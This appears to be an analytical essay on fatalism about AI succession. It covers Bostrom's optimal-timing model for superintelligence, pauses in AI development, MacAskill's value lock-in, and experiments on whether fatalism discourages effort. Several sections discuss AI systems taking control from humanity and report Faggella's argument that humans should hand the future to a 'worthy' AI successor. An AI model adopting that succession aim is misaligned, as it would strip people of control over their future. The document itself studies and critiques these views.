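The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If the chance of survival is 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99. An effort that raises the chance to 2 per cent changes the odds to 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. This multiplies the odds by 99/49, or about 2.02. The base-2 logarithm of 2.02 is about 1.01, so the effort is worth about one bit.

One bit adds many more percentage points when the starting chance is higher. From 50 per cent, one bit takes the chance to about 67 per cent, a gain of 17 points instead of one. Bits and percentage points rank two efforts the same way if both start from the same chance. But percentage points are the better guide to how much to give up for an effort, because they measure how much more likely people are to survive. Yudkowsky allowed for this, writing that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance was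 around 50 per cent and was now trying a little less hard.

This is very different from the lab employee's resignation, although Yudkowsky's forecast is even darker. An effort with no influence would earn no bits, so the score depends on people having some influence, however little. The score also gives them a reason to keep looking for efforts with more influence. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepts log odds as the thing to maximise but argues that talk of dying with dignity is demotivating. It suggests "playing to your outs" instead, an expression from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win.

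Bits also help show what many people can do together, because they add up when each effort multiplies the odds. Suppose that seven independent efforts would each double the odds of survival, starting from a 1 per cent chance. The chance after each one would be about 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39 and 56 per cent. The first effort adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but only because of the order in which they happen, since each doubles the odds. Real efforts overlap and interfere, so seven would probably achieve less than this. But anyone who looked only at the first might reasonably wonder whether a gain of one percentage point was worth the trouble.

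## The worthy successor proposal: manner and timing if succession is granted

If the fatalist is right, control over the future will pass from humans to AI systems whatever anyone does. But an outcome that is fixed in broad terms may still be open in its details, as with the day of Socrates' death. "AI will succeed humanity" doesn't specify which AI, what happens to the humans, whether they agreed to it or when it happens. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, has made a proposal that depends on these details.

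### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella says the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to have it, not humans, decide how life develops from then on. The quotations come from a Wired report, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium he held in San Francisco. He told the reporter that the event was about the "posthuman transition", not about AI that forever serves humanity as a tool.

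At another symposium, in New York, Faggella explained why he would accept this. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, it would be too narrow to tie all our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes", as *The people who want AI to replace humanity* quotes him. A worthy successor would presumably have to be conscious as well as wise, since a brilliant system that experienced nothing could not carry the flame after humans died out. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, adds that Faggella talks about "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro, who once held similar views and now rejects them, describes Faggella as believing that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and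 then step aside.

Faggella wants people to do a good deal before they step aside. The notes to his podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith* list his questions: who holds power in AI development and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future people should aim for, and what they should do about it. He also wants people to discuss the subject openly. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his complaint that the big laboratories know AI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it".

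The hardest part of Faggella's definition is deciding who "you" refers to. About 100 people attended the San Francisco event, and some eight billion others would have to live with the result. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and that this option was available. Carson might not gladly prefer any AI ruler, however wise. Even Faggella's guests disagree about what a successor is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, told him that the successor should be a wiser civilisation, with AI as tools that help people think more clearly. On that view, humans might never give up control.

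Faggella's proposal combines the claim that humanity ought to hand over the future to a worthy AI with the claim that, if control is going to pass to AI anyway, a worthy successor would be better than an unworthy one. These claims are separable, so Carson could accept the second while opposing the first.

Both claims assume that human effort affects which successor we get. In Chrysippus's terms, the worthiness of the successor must be co-fated with what people do, even if succession itself isn't. If we would get the same AI whatever people did, telling them to aim for a worthy one would be like telling the dog tied to the cart to choose a better road. A fatalist about succession can therefore support Faggella's proposal only if they think people can still affect the manner of succession.

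### What could still vary

People's most obvious influence is over which AI takes control, because companies choose what to train and which systems to release. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, includes the values of AI systems, AI rights, the governance of space and collective decision-making among the things people could work on now. But people's influence may fade if AI systems design their own successors. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of passing on a given value, the chance that the value survives ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent per generation it would be about 90 per cent, so how reliably AI systems copy values matters as much as which values developers start with.

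The successors might also be people who had merged with machines, as Sutton's phrase "augmented humans" allows. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that this won't happen by default. Surgeons could implant swords or guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to, and an implanted calculator is not much better than a handheld one. Really merging with AI would mean rewiring the brain until it was unclear whether it was still yours. Anyone who wants this kind of successor therefore has to work for it, and probably has to finish before AI takes over.

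Humans who survived succession might have no say in anything, or they might keep their own courts, their property and a veto over decisions that affect them. Governments could write such protections into law now, but after a transfer of control the protections would last only if the AI systems chose to respect them. So people can affect their later position mostly by influencing which AI takes control.

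Succession could be voluntary, as Sutton wants, only if people consented before the handover, while they could still refuse. People could agree to every step without ever agreeing to the result. A city might let software run its traffic lights, then its budget, then its police, with a vote each time. By the time the residents wanted to take back the budget, the city might have no staff who knew how to write one. *On visions of a good future for humanity* makes the related point that people decide freely, but only among the options their technology allows. Residents could keep more options by training human staff and testing every year that the staff can still take over.

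What people do now can affect how violent a transition is, though it's hard to predict in which direction. Rival states might go to war over who gets advanced AI first, even if no AI system tried to start one. An agreement to slow AI development could make such a war less likely, or cause one if one side accused the other of cheating.

The date of succession can also vary, unless the fatalist has evidence about the date as well as the outcome. Mechanize's founders, who call full automation inevitable, still think barriers can delay it.

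### Whether early choices last

Influence over the manner of succession might be worth little if its effects soon vanished, but MacAskill argues that they might last almost for ever in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his longer paper. He thinks there is more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, begins within ten years, and that several new ways of making choices permanent could quickly follow, one after another.

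One of them is a constitution that an AI enforces. Its drafters would train an AI to understand the constitution, give it the power to enforce it, and store copies of the AI in so many places that nobody could destroy them all. As newer systems learned and changed, the drafters or their heirs could reload the original AI to check that the new ones still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution and treating their answers as final.

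In the past, people with entrenched values eventually died, and their children often disagreed with them. Minds that never aged would remove this source of change, and designers could give new minds exactly the values they wanted. People might even fix their own future beliefs, as a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. New technology has often upset old powers, but it would stop doing so once people or AI systems had invented everything important. If star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first received them might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but he argues that it is likely enough to make steering it very valuable.

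A reader who replied to his summary thought that competition would undo such arrangements. Several AI institutions or immortal rulers with conflicting values might fight until some wiped out others, which would bring back natural selection. Some would probably also want to create new minds unlike themselves. The future would then be no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth.

AI systems that care only about growth could catch up with systems devoted to human welfare surprisingly fast. Suppose the welfare-focused systems start with 99 per cent of all resources and the growth-focused systems with 1 per cent. If the growth-focused systems' holdings grow 1 per cent faster each year relative to the others', the two groups will be equal after about 460 years. But the calculation assumes that caring about human welfare slows growth. Systems that cared about humans could choose to grow just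 as fast and use the proceeds for human welfare later, in which case the shares would stay at 99 and 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the faster group can keep expanding, which it couldn't if others had already claimed all resources and could easily defend them.

Evolution isn't such a good example of erasure either. Nearly all living things still use the same genetic code after more than three billion years of competition, because changing it would ruin thousands of an organism's proteins at once. Competition tends to remove features that are a handicap and leave alone those that would be harmful to change. So the disagreement depends on whether concern for humans would seriously handicap the AI systems that had it, and on whether defence would be easier than attack, neither of which anyone knows.

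Even if competition erased every early choice within a thousand years, it would still matter to the people who lived through the transition whether it was a massacre or a negotiated transfer. If early choices are locked in instead, a bad one could last as long as a good one, so someone who is unsure what a worthy successor would be like has a reason to delay any arrangement that couldn't be changed later.

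### One year's delay

Roughly 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them. Suppose that a transition this year has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would cut this to 19 per cent. With a world population of eight billion, waiting a year would save 80 million lives in expectation. An earlier transition could prevent at most the 60 million deaths from all causes in that year, so waiting is better.

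If the year cuts the risk by only half a point, it saves 40 million lives in expectation and launching now is better. The exact comparison has to allow for the fact that people whom an earlier transition saved from cancer might be killed by the transition itself:

| | Launch now | Wait, risk falls to 19% | Wait, risk falls to 19.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at launch | 8,000 million | 7,940 million | 7,940 million |
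| Chance that the transition is safe | 80% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Expected survivors | 6,400 million | 6,431 million | 6,392 million |

Counted this way, a year's wait breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.6 points.

The example assumes that a disastrous transition kills everyone, that a good one ends death immediately, and that the extra year brings no new dangers. It also counts only people alive today, and counts them equally. Changing these assumptions can reverse the answer. If a disaster would kill half of humanity, the one-point cut saves 40 million lives instead of 80 million, and launching now is better. If superintelligence could prevent only a third of ordinary deaths, waiting is better even if it cuts the risk by only half a point. The fall in risk is also co-fated with the research people do during the year, so a year without research would lose 60 million lives and gain nothing.

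### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the best length of delay in much more detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He compares building it to a risky operation for a fatal heart condition, where the patient has to weigh the danger of surgery against the danger of waiting for a better surgeon.

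He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase expected lifespan if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 per cent.

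Most people who want a delay don't want it to last for ever, so his timing model is more useful. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces it. The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom's results include these:

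| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety research is fairly slow, because very fast research is soon finished and waiting for extremely slow research achieves little.

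Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, the centuries of extra life count for less and the best wait gets longer. With a 3 per cent yearly discount, the best wait for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year is 29 years instead of none. Assuming that life after the transition is much better than life today usually shortens the wait, and assuming that people are averse to gambling with their lives lengthens it.

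A fall from 20 per cent to 19 in a year cuts the remaining risk by 5 per cent. Waiting saved lives in the calculation above, but Bostrom's formula gives "launch now" for this case because he sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match the average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is much lower, at 0.75 per cent (sixty million deaths among eight billion people), because most people die when they are old. On Bostrom's figure, a year's wait would have to cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 18 to be worthwhile.

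If we put 0.75 per cent into his formula instead, the best wait is nearly 11 years. That is an overestimate, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the right answer would still be several years. So most of the waits in his table are probably too short.

A death rate of 2.5 per cent is roughly that of someone in their early seventies in a rich country. Such a person gains from a year's delay only if it cuts a 20 per cent risk by about two points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of dying is about 0.07 per cent, gains if the delay cuts that 20 per cent risk by 0.06 points. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch. He thinks a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. It also matters who controls the date. Using an earlier and simpler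 model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch, which could increase the total risk.

### Pausing late

The speed of safety research probably won't be constant. In a later version of his model, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn much faster once they have a complete system to study. The remaining risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent after 0.3 years and to between 10 and 11 per cent after 1.3 years. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore save over 700 million lives in expectation, while fewer than 80 million people would die of ordinary causes during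 it.

This is why he recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, superintelligence would by default become possible in five years, and the risk would fall by only 5 per cent a year until then. If the risk were 20 per cent and decision-makers could choose the whole schedule, they would do best to skip the five years and then wait 1.3 years. But the case for skipping the five years relies on the same 2.5 per cent death rate, and on rapid learning at the end that nobody has observed.

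Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and the pause he recommends after the capability arrives is a real restraint. Häggström's objection is fairer to the first half of the recommendation, which is to reach that capability quickly.

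Bostrom also considers safety tests. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly, rather than to fix a date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails a test.

### Counting future generations

All these figures leave out people who don't exist yet. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he set aside an analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, and that the best date all things considered depends on factors he doesn't cover. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) distinguishes three views of human extinction. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance because it kills or frightens people. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what is lost, such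 as the lives of later generations. On a pro-extinctionist view, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

On an equivalence view, the comparison between 80 million and 60 million lives is roughly right. On a further-loss view, the ordinary deaths still count, but a disaster is far worse. If a safe transition would allow eight trillion future people to live, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 billion lives in expectation, over 1,000 times the 60 million lost in a year's delay.

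The main drawback of waiting is then that something else might end humanity in the meantime. Binder's result, as Bostrom summarises it, is that the best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose a year's research raised safety from 80 to 81 per cent, a proportional improvement of 1.25 per cent, while the chance of extinction from nuclear war, engineered diseases and so on was 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting would be well worthwhile, and would stay so until a year's research added less than about a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best on this view.

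Faggella's values seem to support patience too. If consciousness is the most precious thing in the universe, and the choice of successor decides whether it spreads or dies out, a small improvement in the chance of choosing well is worth a long wait. But he would measure the risk differently from Bostrom. If a conscious and wise AI killed everyone and replaced humanity, that would be a disaster in Bostrom's model, but Faggella might consider it a success.

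### Who could delay it

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can set the date, and he admits that nobody can. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. It could move the work to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computing power could keep growing during the pause, making progress afterwards more sudden. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which Bostrom counts as a serious loss.

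These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they count most against the broadest pauses. An international ban would need inspections everywhere, perhaps by an authority that might later abuse its power. A leading company could, without any new law, spend part of its lead on extra safety work before releasing a system. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it can't become a permanent ban, but in a close race it would have to be short. Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months.

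On his guess about how fast researchers would learn from a finished system, even a pause of under four months would cut a 20 per cent risk by about six points, saving nearly 500 million lives in expectation. If their learning reduced the risk by a steady 5 per cent a year, the same pause would cut it by only about 0.3 points. That would save some 24 million lives in expectation, while about 18 million people would die of ordinary causes during the pause. The case for a short pause would then be nearly as finely balanced as the case for waiting a year.

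## A coronavirus experiment and an AI poll: does fatalism make people stop trying?

A pause in AI development, of any length, will happen only if people think it is worth asking for. Alexander of Aphrodisias predicted that belief in fate makes people give up. Researchers have tested something close to this prediction, mostly by asking people about diseases.

### One person infects two others, or five

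In late March 2020, as the first coronavirus lockdowns began, Akesson and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in Britain and the United States for their paper "Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic". Participants thought, on average, that one person with the virus would infect 28 others, while expert estimates at the time ranged from one to six.

The researchers told one randomly chosen group that a carrier typically infects two people and another group that a carrier typically infects five. Both figures came from epidemiological studies, and a third group received no figure. Participants said how likely they were to wash their hands often, work from home and stay away from people at high risk, a week later and two months later.

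Believing the virus was more infectious made people slightly less careful. For each extra person they thought a carrier would infect, participants were about half a percentage point less likely to say they would avoid people at high risk, and about a quarter of a point less likely to say they would wash their hands often. There was no clear effect on working from home.

The message itself had a small effect because many people didn't believe it. Those who saw the figure of two still guessed 21 on average, and those who saw five guessed 26. Each extra person in someone's guess lowered their willingness to avoid high-risk people by half a percentage point, so the higher figure reduced it by about 2.5 points. Correcting an overestimate of 20 people would raise willingness by ten points if the effect per person stayed the same, but the experiment never shifted beliefs that far. It also measured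 only what people said they would do.

### When giving up is reasonable

Akesson and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Suppose you have a chance *p* of catching the virus even if you stay at home as much as possible, because you still have to buy food. If you also see your friends, they have a chance *q* of infecting you. Seeing them raises your total risk by *q*(1 − *p*), since it makes a difference only if the shopping hasn't infected you already. A more infectious virus raises both *p* and *q*. If we make them equal for simplicity, the added risk first rises and then falls:

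| Chance from each source | Risk if you only shop | Risk if you also see friends | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Someone whose estimate rises from 50 to 90 per cent therefore has less to gain by staying away from friends. If seeing them is worth a nine-point risk but not a 25-point one, it is reasonable to give up the precaution when their estimate rises, by the same break-even test as for the air-raid shelter.

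The person in the model isn't following the lazy argument, because they have estimated how much difference a precaution makes and would act differently if the estimate changed. "Either I'll catch it or I won't" is just as true at 10 per cent as at 90, so someone who followed the lazy argument consistently would ignore precautions whichever figure they saw. The difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence of reasonable giving up than of the lazy argument, although a frightening figure might also make the lazy argument more tempting.

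Someone can reasonably give up because of a false belief, such as that each carrier infects 28 people. The model also leaves out the effect on other people. If each carrier infects two others, one case leads to 14 more after three rounds (2 + 4 + 8). If each infects five, it leads to 155 (5 + 25 + 125). Early in a pandemic, when few people have had the virus, someone who wants to protect others has much more reason to be careful if it is very infectious. Later on, many of those people would have caught it from somebody else anyway.

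Even a person bound to catch the virus eventually was better off catching it in 2021, after vaccination, than in April 2020.

### HIV in Malawi

The economist Jason Kerwin noted on a World Bank blog that more than one in ten people in Malawi had HIV, yet people there used condoms in only 12 per cent of sex acts. One possible explanation is that some people were so frightened of the virus that they had stopped trying to avoid it.

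The true risk of getting HIV from one unprotected act with an infected partner is about 1 in 1,000. Suppose a man believes it is 40 per cent and has had 20 such acts. He will conclude that he almost certainly has HIV already, so one more act would add only about 0.0015 percentage points to his risk. If he learned the true figure, he would put his chance of having HIV at about 2 per cent, and one more act would add about 0.1 points, nearly 70 times as much. Learning that the virus is less infectious than he thought would therefore give him more reason to protect himself.

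In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2022) tested this in 70 villages in southern Malawi. At first, people greatly overestimated the risk of catching HIV, perhaps partly because of what they had learned at school. The only reference to the transmission rate in the textbooks for the relevant course was a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. In half the villages, interviewers explained that a person who has regular unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 per cent chance of catching HIV in a year.

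One to four months later, interviewers found 1,292 of the participants again. On average, people who had heard the true figure were having slightly more sex, as one would expect if it seemed less dangerous. But among the tenth who had started with the highest estimates of the risk, the information reduced the number of sex acts in the previous week by 49 per cent. These people also became more likely to say they had taken an HIV test.

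This is stronger evidence than the coronavirus experiment, because Kerwin asked people what they had done, not what they intended to do, though they might have misreported it. The pattern doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the model predicts that behaviour will change gradually as beliefs about risk rise, and Kerwin found a sudden reversal in the top tenth. Beliefs about how common HIV was also mattered more than beliefs about how easily it spread. Kerwin suggests that people may think of infection as having a sharp cutoff, with safety on one side and certain infection on the other.

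*Asking God about the Date You Will Die* (2024) describes conversations in which some Malawian men doubted that changing their behaviour was worth the effort. They thought they might die of AIDS anyway, either because God or destiny had fixed it or because the change was too little, too late. Kerwin's information could answer the second reason, which is a mistaken estimate. It doesn't address the first, which treats the death as a simple outcome, like the day of Socrates' death.

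People give up on preventing AI succession for reasons similar to the ones in Kerwin's model. They may think that AI has already gone too far, which is like counting past exposures, or that somebody else will build it, which is like expecting unavoidable ones. Suppose that 20 laboratories each had an independent 40 per cent chance of building an AI that took control. Stopping one would reduce the overall risk by only about 0.002 percentage points, but stopping all 20 would remove it. Nobody can undo past exposures to a virus, but governments could in principle stop all 20 laboratories if none had yet succeeded.

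### Hearing that a virus is unstoppable

Akesson and Kerwin changed people's estimates of a risk. Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested a message closer to what people hear about AI. On 27 March 2020, they gave some Americans an essay arguing that the coronavirus was unstoppable and that it would be better to let it run its course. Others read an essay arguing that social distancing worked and would buy time for a vaccine, and a third group read nothing. The final sample was 851 people.

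The "unstoppable" essay made people slightly more fatalistic and the optimistic one made them slightly less so. But the "unstoppable" essay had no overall effect on support for distancing and similar measures, while the optimistic one increased support a little. Hayes and Clerk think the effects of the "unstoppable" essay cancelled out because some readers became more fatalistic and therefore less supportive, while others resented the pressure to give up and became more supportive.

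That explanation is plausible but uncertain. It relies on a statistical analysis that assumes fatalism reduces support for social distancing, but people who already dislike distancing may also look for reasons to call it useless. Fatalism and support had a very strong negative correlation (−0.78), but the fatalism questionnaire included questions about whether distancing was a good way to fight the virus, so it partly measured the same thing as the questions about support.

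The answers to individual questions are more informative. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average they were neutral, at 4.06, about whether forces they couldn't influence controlled the spread of the virus. But they disagreed, at 2.42, with a statement very like the lazy argument, that whatever will be will be, so it doesn't matter what they do to try to stop the virus. So the average participant accepted having limited influence without concluding that effort was pointless.

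Fatalism may also comfort people. Hayes and Clerk found that, after controlling for other negative emotions, more fatalistic people were more depressed but less afraid. Someone relieved to hear that nothing can be done has a reason to keep believing it that is unrelated to the evidence.

### "No matter what he tried to do"

The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that many people misread determinism in a way Chrysippus would have recognised. *The Lesson of Bypassing*, by Rose and Nichols, describes the experiment, in which some participants imagined a universe where earlier events completely cause everything, including a man's decision to have French fries for lunch. Participants often agreed that in such a universe people's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they do. Nahmias and Murray call this "bypassing", because the causes seem to go around the person's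 mind instead of through it.

Rose and Nichols accept that people give these answers but doubt that confusion explains them. People don't think that a volcano in such a universe erupts regardless of the physical processes beneath it, or that a computer's programs have no effect on what it does. They make the apparent mistake mainly about human choices. Rose and Nichols suggest that people first judge that nobody in this universe has free will, and then say that decisions there have no effect. Their data fitted this order better than the reverse, though only 60 people took part.

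Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis concluded in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* that 81 per cent of 585 participants had misread determinism in at least one of three ways. In one group of 101 people, 96 agreed with at least one statement meant to detect fatalism, such as that the man would have had fries "no matter what he tried to do".

The test was strict, because agreeing with a single statement counted as a mistake. Some determinists would accept one of the statements, that there is no sense in which events could have unfolded differently. When the researchers used each person's average answer instead, the overall failure rate fell, but only to 70 per cent. The dispute continues in the Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), which criticises the habit of adjusting the materials until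 participants give answers that philosophers find more respectable.

These results don't show that most people are ready to follow the lazy argument. In the study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, people's agreement with the fatalist statements was almost unrelated to whether they thought the man had free will or deserved blame. The participants also had no decision of their own to make, and someone who gives a fatalist answer about a stranger's lunch might still look both ways before crossing the road.

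### What Americans expect and what they want

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 67 per cent expected superhuman AI to be developed and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. Yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

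The Institute is not a neutral sponsor, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and in October 2025 published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The descriptions that participants read mentioned both supporters and critics of advanced AI. But participants also rated a list of dangers, including human extinction, and this may have made a pause more attractive. Supporting a pause in the survey required no sacrifice, and people could support several policies at once.

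Still, if 67 per cent expected superhuman AI and 65 per cent backed a pause in work on it, at least 32 per cent of everyone polled must have done both. Expecting superhuman AI did not stop these people from supporting restraint.

We can learn little from the two percentages about whether the forecast weakened support for a pause. It's possible that about half of those who expected superhuman AI backed a pause, along with everyone else, but it's also possible that nearly all of those who expected it backed a pause and nobody else did.

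The pollsters also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do, which gives a little more information:

| Score on AI capabilities | Expect superhuman AI | Oppose developing it under current conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

The people who opposed developing superhuman AI wanted either to forbid it or to allow it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. So the group most confident that it was coming was also the most eager to restrain it, the opposite of what we would expect from simple fatalism. But knowing more about AI could easily lead people both to expect more from it and to worry more about it, and this may hide a discouraging effect of the forecast.

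A poll taken at one time can't separate these possibilities, even with a complete breakdown of the answers. The influence might also run the other way, if people who badly want a pause notice how little governments are doing and conclude that nobody will stop AI. Nor can the poll show what people would have done if they had held different beliefs. A woman who expects superhuman AI and supports a pause might have joined a campaign for one if she had thought it could succeed, but her answers wouldn't reveal that.

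The poll also didn't measure fatalism. Bryson Gillette refers to the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI, but someone can expect it to be developed because they expect nobody to stop it. The 23 per cent who expected prevention included people who thought the technology would fall short. Superhuman AI could also exist without taking control from humans.

### Testing whether inevitability discourages people

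In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Fatalism could be another reason, but the experiment varied the subject of the messages, not how avoidable the danger seemed.

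Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe. The fearful messages raised people's estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly by convincing people that regulation would work. This resembles the coronavirus result, in which the optimistic essay increased support for distancing. But hopeful messages can also improve people's mood, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that an outcome is avoidable.

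A better test would vary two beliefs separately: how likely AI succession is, and how much people could reduce that likelihood by acting together. For example, researchers could give four groups these estimates of the chance of succession:

| | Effort changes little | Effort changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Succession unlikely** | 20% without effort, 19% with it | 20% without effort, 5% with it |
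| **Succession likely** | 95% without effort, 94% with it | 95% without effort, 80% with it |

It is reasonable for people to do less in the left-hand column, where effort reduces the chance by one point instead of 15. They have no such reason to do less in the bottom row than in the top one, because effort reduces the chance equally in both. If the bottom right-hand group did less than the top right-hand group, the high forecast would probably be discouraging them for a bad reason. A fifth group could read the bottom right-hand estimates together with a modern version of Chrysippus's reply. If the reply restored their effort, the lazy argument would be a likely cause of the discouragement.

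The experiment should measure an action that takes time or money, such as writing to a legislator or giving up some of the payment for taking part. If 20 per cent of people would normally do this, researchers would need about 900 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15 per cent. The four main groups would need about 3,600 people in total, almost exactly as many as Akesson and colleagues recruited.

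The harder problem would be finding honest estimates. Akesson and colleagues could show people two real figures because experts disagreed about the virus. Forecasts about AI usually give one probability, not one for each thing people might do, so researchers would have to find experts willing to give separate estimates. Even then, a null result would be hard to interpret, because participants would read one message once, whereas an engineer in San Francisco may hear every week that AI is unstoppable.
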